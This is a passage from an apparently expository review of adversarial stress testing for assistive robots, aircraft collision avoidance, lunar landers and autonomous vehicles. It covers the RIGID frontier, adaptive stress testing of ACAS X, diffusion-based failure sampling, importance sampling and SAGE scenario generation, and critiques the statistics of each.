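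The new robot succeeded in nearly 100% of its rollouts with this person, and forty of these rollouts became the reference data. "Natural" in the experiments therefore means similar to how one simulated person moves with help from a robot trained for that person.

### The failures

He and colleagues first computed frontiers for two robots that differed only in the random seed used in training. For both robots, they found many failures at naturalness scores between 0.4 and 0.8. In the example on their project page, a small jerk of the person's arm makes the robot spin and flail. In other cases, the robot hits the person's head.

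A naturalness score of 0.8 doesn't guarantee that the movement behind a failure is natural. The discriminator scores each moment separately, so a person could move normally for 12 of the 15 seconds, move strangely for the other three, and still score about 0.8, even if the robot fails during those three seconds. At 0.4, the discriminator accepts less than half of the person's behaviour. A tester has to watch the rollouts to find out which movement caused the failure.

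### Testing the curve with people

The researchers asked whether the frontier was *exhaustive* (it encloses every failure a person could produce) and *faithful* (people's judgments of naturalness agree with its scores).

To test whether the frontier was exhaustive, the study had eight novices take the simulated patient's place in virtual reality. They learned the task and its physical constraints, watched three successful rollouts, and then performed similar movements in their own way. One of the paper's authors, acting as an expert, tried to make the robot collide with the simulated body. The novices' and expert's results all fell below the curve. The expert could make the robot fail, but mostly with exaggerated movements.

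This is good evidence that the search finds failures more efficiently than a person does by hand, but weak evidence that the search is exhaustive. Even if the eight novices were a random sample of future users, and 31% of future users could produce a result above the curve, there would be a 5% chance that none of the eight would do so (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05). The instructions also encouraged the novices to imitate the reference movements, so their behavior probably varied less than patients' would over weeks of use.

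The expert found the first robot easier to break, because extending an arm was enough to make it rotate unstably. That robot also had the larger area under the frontier. This match is only weak evidence that the area predicts robustness, since a meaningless score would rank two robots correctly half the time.

In a test of faithfulness, 15 novices compared movements from the search with virtual-reality users' movements that had similar naturalness scores. They judged which were closer to the reference data and saw no large difference. However, the interface showed only one frame from each movement. A frame shows the person's posture but not their speed, so a sudden jerk can look like an ordinary pose. The study therefore supports the discriminator's scores as a measure of natural posture, but it can't confirm that the jerk that sends the robot spinning looks natural.

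### Two follow-up studies

In each of two further studies, five novices rated 30 pairs of trajectories on scales from 0 to 7. The pairs in the first study differed by less than 0.1 in naturalness and by more than 0.3 in damage. Participants rated how well the robot achieved its goal and how much danger it caused, and the researchers subtracted the goal rating from the danger rating. The trajectories with higher damage on the plot also received higher danger scores.

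Subtracting the success rating from the danger rating mixes danger with failure to help. Suppose participants give a robot that scratches the itch safely 7 for success and 0 for danger, for a score of −7. A robot that never moves gets 0 for both, so it scores 0 and counts as far more dangerous, although it can't hurt anyone. The study's result shows that the damage score tracks poor assistance in general, but it doesn't show how well the score tracks injuries.

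The second study reversed the selection by using trajectories with similar damage but different naturalness. Participants rated how closely each trajectory resembled the reference, and trajectories with higher naturalness scores got higher ratings. This supports the naturalness scale more directly than the study with 15 judges, which tested only whether trajectories with equal scores looked equally natural. But the ratings come from only five people, and having them rate more pairs wouldn't show how much another five people would disagree with them.

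All these judges compared movements with those of a simulated person. None of the studies tested whether a patient would move that way, and an odd movement could match the simulated person's if that was equally odd.

### Four ways of training the robot

He and colleagues then used the area under the frontier to compare four training methods.

| Training method | Area (smaller is better) | Success rate |
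|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.630 | 100% |
| Population training | 0.584 | 83% |
| PALM | 0.668 | 95% |
| Retraining on RIGID's failures | 0.473 | 100% |

Population training exposed one robot to three simulated people who had learned their movements from different random starting points. The robot's area was 7% smaller than the baseline's, but it failed in about one rollout in six with people who moved naturally. A robot like this is hard to recommend, since it will encounter ordinary movements most often.

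*Learning Representations that Enable Generalization in Assistive Tasks* (He, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) introduced PALM, which trains a network to predict the person's next action from recent movements. The network first compresses those movements into a few numbers that describe the person, and the robot uses these numbers to choose its own actions. For the frontier experiment, the robot practised with people whose itches could be anywhere on either arm.

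According to the text of the 2023 paper, the existing robustness methods improved on ordinary reinforcement learning. The paper's table contradicts this, because PALM's area is 6% larger than the baseline's. In 2022, He and colleagues had found that PALM coped better than other methods with simulated people it hadn't met in training, such as people with itches on a part of the arm left out of training. Both results could be right, because a robot may learn to find an itch in a new place and still fail when a search chooses the person's movements to confuse it.

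It is also possible that neither PALM nor population training changed the area. The table gives one area per method and no measure of spread, and the two baseline robots, which differed only in their random seed, had different areas. Separating the effect of the method from chance would require several robots per method.

### Retraining on the failures

Retraining on RIGID's failures reduced the area by 25% without lowering the success rate. The researchers hand-picked the adversarial people on the baseline robot's frontier who had caused the lowest rewards at naturalness scores between 0.2 and 0.8. They then resumed training the robot with these people in 15% of the samples and the original simulated person in the rest.

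He and colleagues tested the retrained robot with a new search for failures, which is harder than replaying the failures it had trained on. But the same procedure, using the same simulator and the same idea of what is natural, produced both the training cases and the final score. The other methods had no such preparation, so the paper calls the retrained robot an oracle, meaning a comparison that has privileged information.

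The retrained robot also got more training than the baseline. Training a second robot for the same extra time, either with the original person or with randomly disturbed movements in 15% of the samples, would show how much of the gain came from the failures RIGID found. A virtual-reality test with new users would show whether the gain extends to people. The paper reports neither test. Its result is a useful first step because it shows that a robot can learn to withstand this kind of search, but it doesn't show that patients would be safer.

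### Natural compared with whom?

The reference person is the biggest weakness of these experiments. In 2022, He and colleagues had described their target users as people with partial arm function, for example after a spinal cord injury, and varied how much effort the simulated people made. They wrote then that they never expected to capture human diversity perfectly.

An unrealistic reference can make the search report failures that no patient would cause, or miss failures that real patients would cause. If the simulated person has an odd habit that helped it earn reward, the search can use that habit against the robot with little penalty, and the resulting failure will look natural to the tester. If real patients have tremors and the simulated person doesn't, the search is penalized for trembling and may never report the failures that tremors cause.

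Erickson, Gu and Kemp (2020), in *Assistive VR Gym*, had already shown that test results with simulated people can badly mislead a developer. They trained robots to help motionless simulated people, then tested the robots with eight able-bodied volunteers in virtual reality. A Jaco arm on a wheelchair successfully scratched an itch in 48% of simulated trials but in none of the trials with volunteers. It sometimes moved behind the wheelchair instead of towards the itch.

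The main cause was that the simulated male and female bodies each had a fixed height and never bent at the waist. Erickson and colleagues trained new robots on simulated bodies with varied torso heights and waist angles. With the volunteers, the new Jaco robot succeeded in 62% of trials. The old and new robots had performed about equally well in simulation, so the simulation results didn't reveal the problem. A frontier built around the original simulated people could have missed the problem too, because it would have counted sitting at an ordinary but different height as a departure from the reference.

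More recent simulated people look much more varied, but their movements can still be too easy for a robot. *GenPHRI* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to generate caregiving scenes from written descriptions. The researchers trained a robot on 1,000 simulated demonstrations with 100 different bodies, then tested it on 12 real people. The robot made three passes along each person's forearm with a scratching tool, and they counted how many of five markers it touched. In one condition, participants moved their arm once during the second pass, as far as they liked.

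| | Arm still | Arm moved |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated people | 92% | 92% |
| Real people | 79% | 63% |

Arm movement made no difference to the robot's score in simulation, where the arm shifted by only 2 to 3 cm, but lowered it by 16 percentage points with real people. The gap between the rows partly reflects a looser standard in simulation, where passing within 2 cm of a marker was enough, but that can't explain why only real movement lowered the score. The drop isn't surprising in itself, because Wang and colleagues hadn't trained the robot on moving people. But a tester who relied on the simulated movements would have concluded that arm movement was harmless.

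### Models trained on recorded motion

He and colleagues suggest building the reference from recordings of people helping each other or working with a robot. In *Learning Robot Policies for Whole-Body Mobility Assistance via Dynamic Human Motion Generation*, Ban, Nagai and colleagues (2026) built a simulated patient that could supply such a reference. Their robot helps people stand up from a chair, or lifts them and carries them a short distance.

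They recorded six people with motion-capture cameras, twelve times for each task. For standing up, a second person played the robot's part with two sticks for arms. The simulated patient then learned from a reward with three parts:

$$r_t=r_t^{S}+w^{D}r_t^{D}+w^{G}r_t^{G}$$

The first part, $r_t^S$, rewards realism. A discriminator $D$ compares the patient's moment-to-moment movement with the recordings, and the reward, $-\log(1-D)$, increases as $D$ rates the movement as more likely to be real. The second part, $r_t^D$, rewards variety. At the start of each rollout the patient receives a random list of four numbers, and the reward is higher if a second network can work out the list from the interaction, so the patient has to move differently for different lists. The third part, $r_t^G$, rewards progress on the task, such as raising the head to stand up. The weights $w^D$ and $w^G$ set how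 much variety and progress count.

To see what each part contributed, Ban and colleagues trained four versions of the patient for standing up. All four received the task reward.

| Additional reward | Realism score | Spread of joint angles |
|---|---|---|
| Realism and variety | 0.384 | 5.2° |
| Realism only | 0.356 | 1.7° |
| Variety only | 0.002 | 8.1° |
| None | 0.003 | 2.8° |

A realism score of 0.5 would mean that an ideal discriminator, trained on equal amounts of real and simulated movement, couldn't tell the two apart. Even the best version falls short of that. Each version had its own discriminator, so small differences between the scores mean little.

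The last row raises a concern about the RIGID experiments, because their reference person also learned from a task reward without any recordings. Ban and colleagues' patient did a different task in a different simulator, so the score doesn't directly apply to RIGID. But it shows that a simulated person can learn to cooperate with a robot without learning to move like a human.

The second row shows a different danger, a reference patient who moves realistically but always in nearly the same way. A search using this reference would treat ordinary variation as unnatural. The reference motions must be both realistic and varied for the frontier to apply to a range of patients.

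### What a recorded frontier would need

Ban and colleagues' reward is close to the one RIGID uses. If a tester replaced $r_t^G$ with the negative of the robot's reward, the patient would try to move realistically while making the robot fail. The weight $w^G$ would then act like $1/\lambda$, and varying it would trace a frontier with recorded human motion as the reference. Nobody appears to have published such a frontier yet. Ban and colleagues instead tested their robots on randomly drawn cases, where they succeeded 95.7% of the time at standing up and 74.0% at lifting and carrying.

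The researchers also varied the patient's strength by limiting how much force the joints could produce. A robot trained with both full-strength and quarter-strength patients succeeded in 95.7% of standing-up trials across four strength levels, compared with 90.3% for one trained only with full-strength patients. The second robot's success rate had a standard deviation of 7.1 points between groups of trials, so the benefit of including weaker patients in training is uncertain. Still, if the reference included weak patients, weakness would not count as unnatural in a search.

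Each recording lasted 10 to 20 seconds, which gives only two to four minutes for each task, less than the ten minutes of simulated movement that RIGID used. A search could also push this patient into situations for which it has no realistic response. Ban and colleagues designed it to react to a robot that does its job, and they discarded rollouts in which the robot behaved too strangely, which are the ones RIGID looks for.

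In *Learning to Assist*, Shibata, Yamazaki and colleagues (2026) use recordings of one person helping another to train simulated versions of both people together, so that each responds to the other's movements. They weaken the simulated recipient's joints to imitate impairment. The pair completed 83% of the tasks from one collection of recordings and 73% from another. A recipient like this could replace RIGID's simulated patient. But the recordings show people accepting help from another person, who is unlikely to lose control when the recipient jerks an arm.

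To judge whether a patient's reaction to a malfunctioning robot is natural, a tester needs recordings of people reacting to one. Collecting them with a physical robot could injure someone. Virtual reality avoids that risk, so developers could use sessions like those with the eight novices to collect reference data as well as to check the finished curve.

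## How probable are the failures that are found?

The robots in the itch task failed with simulated people at naturalness scores as high as 0.8. These scores compare movements with reference data, but they don't measure how often a hospital should expect the failure. To estimate that, a tester needs a *disturbance model*, which gives the probability of everything the environment might do to the system under test, such as a gust of wind, a sensor error or another driver's manoeuvre.

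Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguish between finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the failure rate. A tester can find a failure without a disturbance model, but needs one for the other two tasks.

### The likeliest path to failure

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, write $x_t$ for the disturbance at step $t$, $s_t$ for the state of the simulation and $E$ for the set of failures. If the run ends at step $T$, the search solves

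$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}}\;\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}p(x_t\mid s_t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad s_T\in E$$

RIGID trades damage against naturalness, whereas this search insists on a failure and then maximises its probability. A reinforcement-learning agent chooses the disturbances and receives a reward at each step:

$$r_t=\begin{cases}R_E & \text{if the run ends in failure}\\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one}\\ \log p(x_t\mid s_t) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

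The logarithms sum to the logarithm of the product, so a higher total means a more probable path. The miss distance $d$ measures how close the run came to failure, so the agent has something to improve before it finds a failure.

The bonus $R_E$ has to be large. Suppose one path has a log-likelihood of −10 and misses by 20, for a total of −30, while another ends in failure with a log-likelihood of −45. With no bonus, the near miss scores higher, but a bonus of 100 raises the failure's score to 55. Every failure gets the same bonus, so likelihood alone determines their ranking, and the agent gets no extra reward for making a crash worse.

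### Near mid-air collisions

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They looked for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. A statistical model built from radar data described how pilots normally fly. The simulated pilots obeyed every instruction, but took five seconds to respond to the first and three to respond to each later one.

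The Federal Aviation Administration supplied ACAS X as compiled software, so the search couldn't read or reset its internal state. The agent therefore chose only the seed of the simulator's random-number generator at each step. The simulator used the seed to draw the pilots' next commands from the statistical model. Because the same seeds produce the same flight, the agent could return to a promising moment by replaying the seeds that led to it. It built a tree of seed sequences, revisited the branches with high rewards and occasionally tried new seeds.

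The search found near mid-air collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft, while random simulation found none in the same computing time. In several cases, the aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting, so the aircraft told to climb was now the lower one and climbed towards the other. In others, a pilot briefly flew against the instruction before obeying it. Most of the near collisions had several causes, such as a turn that shortened the time available and a badly timed change of altitude.

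With three aircraft, the search found near mid-air collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. In some of these, each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, and all three then got the same instruction, so they converged without separating vertically. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

The 18% can't be read as a failure rate, because the starting positions favoured close encounters and the search steered the pilots towards failures. Lee and colleagues cite a study of about six million simulated encounters in which a later prototype had near mid-air collisions at a rate of 0.017%, about a thousandth of 18%.

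The likelihoods don't give a rate either. Lee and colleagues report a probability density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for one of the altitude crossings, but a density depends on the units used. If the model measured vertical speed in feet per second instead of feet per minute, the density would be 60 times higher at every step. Densities can rank paths of the same length, though even the path with the highest density may not resemble a typical failure.

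The researchers compared ACAS X with TCAS, the system it was to replace, by running both in parallel with the same random seeds and searching for cases in which only one failed. They searched 2,700 encounters for each kind of case and kept the ten best paths from each encounter. ACAS X alone failed on 28 paths from 10 encounters, and TCAS alone failed on 39 paths from 22. This agrees with other studies that found ACAS X safer, but the counts can't be used to measure how much safer, because paths from the same encounter may be near-copies.

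### One likely path or many unlikely ones

The most likely failure path may account for only a small share of the total probability of failure. Suppose a car can crash in two ways. A blown tyre causes a crash along a single path, with a probability of 10⁻⁶. A misjudged merge causes a crash along any of 10,000 slightly different paths, each with a probability of 10⁻⁹. Together, the merge paths have a probability of 10,000 × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻⁵, ten times that of the tyre path.

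Adaptive stress testing would return the tyre problem, because no single merge path is as likely. If the developer fixed the tyre problem completely, the crash rate would fall from 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁵, a reduction of 9%. Fixing the merge problem instead would reduce it by 91%.

A tester can avoid this mistake by sampling from the *failure distribution*, the distribution of disturbances given that the system fails:

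$$p^*(x)=\frac{\mathbf{1}[x\text{ causes a failure}]\;p(x)}{P(\text{failure})}$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Among 1,000 crashes drawn from this distribution, about 909 would involve merges and about 91 would involve blown tyres.

### Sampling the failure distribution

The direct way to get such a sample is to simulate ordinary conditions and keep the failures, but this takes far too long if failures are rare. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, train a diffusion model to generate the disturbances instead. They measure each run by its *robustness*, the margin by which the system avoided failure. For a simulated lunar lander, this is the distance between the touchdown point and the edge of the landing pad. The algorithm works as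 follows:

1. Draw disturbances from the assumed model $p$, simulate them and record the robustness of each run.
2. Set a threshold so that the worst half of the runs fall below it.
3. Train the diffusion model to generate disturbances that produce a requested robustness.
4. Request values spread evenly between the threshold and failure, simulate the results and record the robustness they actually produce.
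5. Calculate a new threshold from these runs, add them to the collection, and retrain the model on all the runs below the old threshold.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the threshold reaches failure.

In the first round, half the landers might touch down within 0.15 units of the pad's edge. In the next round, half might land within 0.08 units, and eventually half might miss the pad. This lets the model progress gradually from ordinary landings to one-in-a-million failures.

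Delecki and colleagues tested the diffusion method on five problems, including an inverted pendulum, a car at a junction, a lander and an F-16 autopilot that pulls the aircraft up before it hits the ground. To see what true failures looked like, they also ran ordinary simulations until they had 1,000 failures for each problem. The lander missed the pad only about once in 1.8 million runs, so this took two billion simulations, or 520 days on a single processor core, compared with 100,000 simulations for the diffusion method.

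The baselines were adaptive stress testing and the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly fits a simple distribution to the worst runs. In the table, fidelity measures how closely the generated failures resemble true ones, and coverage is the share of true failures that have a generated failure nearby.

| Problem and method | Fidelity | Coverage | Share of samples that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lander, diffusion | 0.653 | 0.876 | 67% |
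| Lander, adaptive stress testing | 0.113 | 0.031 | 91% |
| Lander, cross-entropy | none | none | 0% |
| F-16, diffusion | 0.886 | 0.981 | 69% |
| F-16, adaptive stress testing | 0.156 | 0.002 | 41% |
| F-16, cross-entropy | 0.742 | 0.341 | 42% |

Adaptive stress testing has low coverage, as expected for a method that looks for the single most likely failure. It made the lander miss the pad in 91% of runs, but almost always in the same way. The diffusion model generated failures in which the lander drifted off either side of the pad.

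The percentages in the last column describe the sampler, not the lander, which almost never fails in ordinary runs. The algorithm uses the disturbance model only for the first batch. No later step checks whether the generated disturbances have the right relative probabilities, so errors in the diffusion model could build up from round to round. The high coverage suggests this didn't happen on these problems. But on a problem too hard for two billion ordinary simulations, a tester would have no true failures to check the results against.

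### Planning around possible failures

A system can also use failure samples while it operates. In *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer, 2025), a simulated car crosses a junction while another vehicle approaches. Sensor errors can make the car misjudge the other vehicle's position and speed. At each step, a diffusion model generates 200 sequences of sensor errors that might cause a collision. The planner simulates them, keeps the 40 that bring the vehicles closest together, and chooses a route that stays as far as possible from every position the other vehicle might occupy.

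The original diffusion model needed 1,000 denoising steps and took about 25 seconds to generate 1,000 samples, which is too slow for driving. The researchers therefore trained a second model to imitate it in a single step, which took 0.28 seconds. The faster model covered fewer kinds of failure, with coverage falling from 0.90 to 0.20 when the other vehicle came from the north. Unless the vehicle came from the south, only 1% to 2% of the generated sequences caused a collision, so most of the planner's 40 "failures" were probably near misses.

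Even so, the planner had fewer collisions than a standard driving model, with 11 in 130,000 runs against 29 in the same number. This wasn't merely because it waited longer, since it failed to reach the destination in time in 85.6% of runs, compared with 86.7% for the standard model. Delays this frequent would make either car of little use on a real road.

### Testing in harsher traffic

A tester can use *importance sampling* to estimate a failure rate without waiting for rare events, by making those events more common and then correcting for the change. Suppose a nearby driver cuts in with probability 0.001, and the tested car crashes in 20% of these cases and in no others. The true crash rate is 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002.

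The tester now makes the simulated driver cut in half the time. In 1,000 tests there will be about 500 cut-ins and 100 crashes, which looks like a crash rate of 10%. But cut-ins were 500 times as common as on the road, so each crash counts for only 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002 of a crash. The estimate is

$$\frac{100\times0.002}{1000}=0.0002$$

which matches the true rate. In general, if $p$ is the natural distribution of test cases and $q$ is the one the tester samples from, the estimate from $n$ tests is

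$$\hat\mu=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[x_i\text{ causes a crash}]\;\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Estimating the rate with a standard error of 10% would take about 500,000 tests in natural traffic but only about 900 in the harsher traffic.

Long drives make this harder, because a test's weight is the product of the weights at all its steps, so their random variation compounds. If reweighting a single step increases the number of tests needed by 5%, reweighting 200 such steps increases it by a factor of 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000, which can cancel the benefit.

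In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021), the surrounding cars drive naturally most of the time and learn in training when to make a dangerous manoeuvre and which one to make. If a drive has only three such moments, the 5% increase applies three times and compounds to 16%. *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) writes the weight as $p(x_c)/q(x_c)$, where $x_c$ contains only the variables that the tester changed. The other variables keep their natural distribution, so their probabilities cancel out.

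Yang and colleagues also made the weighted results less variable. They subtracted from each result a quantity that is known to average zero but tends to be high when the result is high, which leaves the average result unchanged. They report that this cut the number of tests by roughly another factor of ten.

### Choosing which manoeuvres to make

The best manoeuvres to test are those that are both reasonably common and likely to cause a crash. Let $\phi(a\mid s)$ be the natural probability that a surrounding car makes manoeuvre $a$ in situation $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ the probability of a crash if it does. The ideal sampling probability is

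$$\psi^*(a\mid s)=\frac{Q(s,a)\,\phi(a\mid s)}{\sum_{a'}Q(s,a')\,\phi(a'\mid s)}$$

In the example only cut-ins cause crashes, so the formula gives cut-ins a probability of 1. But testers don't know $Q$ in advance, since it depends on the car being tested, so they calculate it for a *surrogate*, a simple driving model that stands in for the car.

In *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) combined three surrogates, with normal, aggressive and cautious driving styles, and learned from test results how much weight to give each one for a particular car. Ordinary reinforcement learning does this poorly because almost none of the situations in its training data lead to a crash.

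They therefore adapted dense reinforcement learning, which Feng and others introduced in 2023. This method removes the uneventful steps from the record of a drive and joins the critical ones. If a drive has 200 steps and only steps 40, 41 and 90 matter, the program learns as if step 90 came directly after step 41. A crash at the end then affects the value of the earlier decisions directly, instead of passing through dozens of uneventful steps. In Yang and colleagues' version, each drive also starts in a critical situation.

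The study tested three simulated cars in overtaking scenarios lasting up to 20 seconds. Testing stopped when the margin of error fell to 30% of the estimated crash rate.

| Tested car | Natural traffic | Surrogates weighted equally | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard driving model | 123 million tests | 4.46 million (28 times fewer) | 2.78 million (44 times fewer) |
| Recalibrated driving model | 70.1 million | 1.94 million (36 times) | 1.52 million (46 times) |
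| Reinforcement-learning policy | 157 million | 5.74 million (27 times) | 3.67 million (43 times) |

Learning the weights took another 35,000 to 49,000 tests, which is comparatively few. One of the surrogates was identical to the first tested car, and the program correctly gave it 95% of the weight. However, even the fastest method needed more than 1.5 million simulated tests per car, far too many for a test track.

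### Crashes the surrogate misses

Importance sampling is unbiased as long as every possible crash has some chance of appearing in the tests, but in practice that chance may be too small to help. When Yang and colleagues used only the cautious surrogate to test the standard driving model, the estimate did not converge to the true crash rate. The surrogate avoided crashing in situations where the tested car crashed, so the harsher traffic rarely included those situations.

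The cut-in example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose the vehicle ahead also brakes hard with probability 0.001, and the tested car crashes in 20% of those cases. The true crash rate rises to 0.0004. The surrogate handles hard braking easily, so the tester samples it with probability only 0.00001, which gives each braking crash a weight of 100.

There is a 99.8% chance that 1,000 tests produce no braking crash. The tester then reports about 0.0002, half the true rate, and the margin of error looks small because the cut-in crashes give similar estimates. In the remaining 0.2% of cases, a single braking crash raises the estimate to about 0.1, or 250 times the true rate. The average over many repetitions still equals the true rate.

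Using several surrogates reduces this risk, provided they fail in different ways. Dense reinforcement learning doesn't remove the risk, because this version also uses the surrogates to determine which situations count as critical, so the program never learns from a situation that all of them handle safely.

### Errors in the disturbance model

Even a perfect sampling method can only calculate the failure rate under the assumed disturbance model. Rare failures depend on the tails of that model, where testers have the least data. Suppose a system fails whenever a sensor error exceeds 5, and the tester assumes these errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. The predicted failure rate is about 3 in 10 million. If one reading in a hundred actually comes from a Gaussian with three times the standard deviation, the true rate is about 1,700 times higher. The tester could easily miss this,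 since there is an 83% chance that 200 recorded readings would contain no error larger than 5 in either direction.

Estimated failure rates depend just as much on whether errors at different time steps are assumed to be independent. Delecki and colleagues found that the sensor errors in the lander's failures amounted to a constant offset in position and orientation. Their disturbance model had a mean of zero and a variance of 0.31. If the errors at all 200 steps are independent, their average will be more than 0.2 from zero in fewer than one run in a million. Yet 0.2 is well under half the typical error of a single reading, and a slightly miscalibrated sensor could be off by that much on every landing. The failure rate of one in 1.8 million is therefore a poor guide to how often a real lander would fail if its sensors can drift.

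A model can also overestimate how probable a failure is. In some of the near mid-air collisions that Lee and colleagues found, an aircraft in level flight suddenly climbed or dived towards another just as they were about to pass. The researchers believe that this is even rarer than their model predicts, because real pilots get an early warning about nearby traffic and the simulator did not include that warning. How rare it is matters for the design of ACAS X, which could prevent more of these near collisions by intervening earlier but would then also interrupt many harmless flights.

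Wang and colleagues' planner has a similar limitation. They trained and tested it with the same Gaussian sensor noise and the same model of the other driver, so the drop from 29 collisions to 11 doesn't show how well it would perform with a faulty sensor or near a driver who ignores the rules.

With importance sampling, a tester can check how much the assumptions matter without repeating any simulations. The tests come from $q$, so changing $p$ changes only the weights. If cut-ins have a probability of 0.003 instead of 0.001, the weight of each crash rises from 0.002 to 0.006 and the estimated failure rate rises to 0.0006. A tester can therefore report a range of failure rates for a range of plausible disturbance models, but only if the original tests included the relevant events often enough.

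### Ships on a collision course

Sitorus and colleagues apply adaptive stress testing to a ship's collision-avoidance system. An agent controls several other ships and tries to cause a collision. The simulator links separate models of the hull, rudder, machinery and other parts, which different companies may have built and may not want to disclose. The agent observes only these models' outputs, so its network has a memory that helps it infer the rest from earlier observations.

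In earlier work, the agent set the other ship's acceleration at fixed intervals, which could produce jerky pursuits that no crew would attempt. Sitorus and colleagues let the agent choose only waypoints. The ship must come close to its current waypoint before the agent can set another, and each new waypoint must bring the ship closer to its destination. The reward also discourages abrupt changes of course. They report that the trained agent worked in different encounters and remained effective when they switched to another version of the collision-avoidance system.

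These rules exclude absurd manoeuvres, but they don't give the probability of a route. A ship that turns smoothly into another's path obeys all of them, whether crews do this once a month or never. If testers fitted the probabilities of the waypoints to recorded ship tracks, they could rank the collisions by likelihood and use importance sampling to estimate how often such collisions would occur.

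## What is the trade-off for driving policies?

Testers of driving policies have a resource that the itch task lacked: large collections of recorded traffic. A tester can take one recorded scene, let the policy drive one of the cars, and change the path of another car, the *opponent*, until the two collide. The road and the remaining traffic stay as recorded. If $\tau$ is the opponent's recorded path and $\delta$ is the change, the search solves

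$$\max_{\delta}\;J(\tau+\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\tau+\delta\in\mathcal{V}$$

where $J$ measures the danger to the tested driver and $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of paths the tester accepts.

In *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation Through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025) ran this search in two passes. First, the tested driver drove through the original scene while the program recorded its path. The program then gave the opponent a new path aimed at the recorded one and ran the scene again. In this second run, the tested driver could react to the opponent, but the opponent stayed on its new path regardless.

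### Earlier generators

Without a good limit on the opponent's path, this kind of search produces collisions from which a developer learns little. *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors* (Hao, Cui and colleagues, 2023) gives examples in which cars collide rear to rear.

STRIVE (2022) restricted the search to the outputs of a traffic model trained on recorded driving, much as Zhao and colleagues searched the outputs of an image generator. KING (2022) adjusted the opponent's path using a simple model of vehicle dynamics, which keeps the path physically possible for a car. CAT (2023) used a network to predict where a car might go next, reweighted the predicted paths by their chance of a collision, and picked the most dangerous one. Hao and colleagues trained the opponent with a reward for driving like a human, using the imitation-learning method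 that RIGID adapts.

These limits do not prevent all odd behaviour. Nie and colleagues report that CAT sometimes chose a path on which the opponent spun in place. Each generator also has a fixed balance between danger and realism, so a tester who wants a different balance usually has to retune or retrain it.

### Ranking the opponent's paths

Nie and colleagues designed SAGE, short for Steerable Adversarial scenario GEnerator, to make that balance adjustable. It starts from the same prediction network as CAT and fine-tunes it on comparisons between paths. For each of 370 recorded scenes, the network proposes 32 paths for the opponent. A program marks a path as infeasible if the car would cross the edge of the road or hit a background vehicle. It then forms up to eight pairs according to two rules:

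1. A feasible path always ranks above an infeasible one, however dangerous the infeasible one is.
2. Of two feasible paths, the one with the higher score ranks first, provided the scores differ by more than 0.2.

The score weighs danger against a realism penalty. If the cars collide at time $t$ in a scene of length $T$, the danger is $10(1-t/T)$. Otherwise it is $e^{-0.2d}$, where $d$ is the smallest distance in metres between the cars' centres. A collision halfway through the scene has a danger of 5. A near miss at 2.5 metres has a danger of 0.61, which is higher than that of a collision in the last 6% of the scene.

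The penalty has two parts. The kinematic part penalises hard acceleration, hard cornering and fast rotation. The behaviour part penalises turning through more than half a circle and rotating quickly at low speed. Neither part reaches zero, because the thresholds are soft. With the printed weights, a car that drives straight at constant speed gets a kinematic penalty of about 1.87 and a behaviour penalty of about 0.21.

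For each pair, training makes the better path $\tau^w$ more likely and the worse path $\tau^l$ less likely by minimising

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau^w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau^w)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau^l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau^l)}\Big]\Big)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original network, $\pi_\theta$ is the fine-tuned one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Nie and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05. If the better path becomes twice as likely and the worse one half as likely, the loss falls only from 0.693 to 0.659. Training therefore keeps pushing the two probabilities apart, and the network can move far from the original traffic model.

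The program applies the first rule strictly when it forms the pairs, but the trained network only learns a strong preference for feasible paths. Nearly 90% of its paths were feasible during training. Removing the rule raised the line-crossing penalty from 1.084 to 11.65. Replacing the rule with an ordinary weighted term raised the line-crossing penalty only to 1.491, so most of the benefit came from including the map at all.

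### Mixing two models

SAGE needs only two fine-tuned networks. The first is trained with a weight of 0.9 on danger and 0.1 on realism, and the second with the weights reversed. A maneuver's score is its weighted danger minus its weighted penalty for being unrealistic. Suppose a violent swerve has a danger of 6 and a penalty of 8, while a gentle lane change has a danger of 1 and a penalty of 2.2. With the first set of weights, the swerve scores 4.6 and the lane change 0.68, so the first network is trained to favor the swerve. With the second set, the swerve scores −6.6 and the lane change −1.88, so the second network is trained to favor the lane change.

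To get a balance in between, the tester averages the two networks' parameters:

$$\theta(\alpha)=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{real}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{adv}}$$

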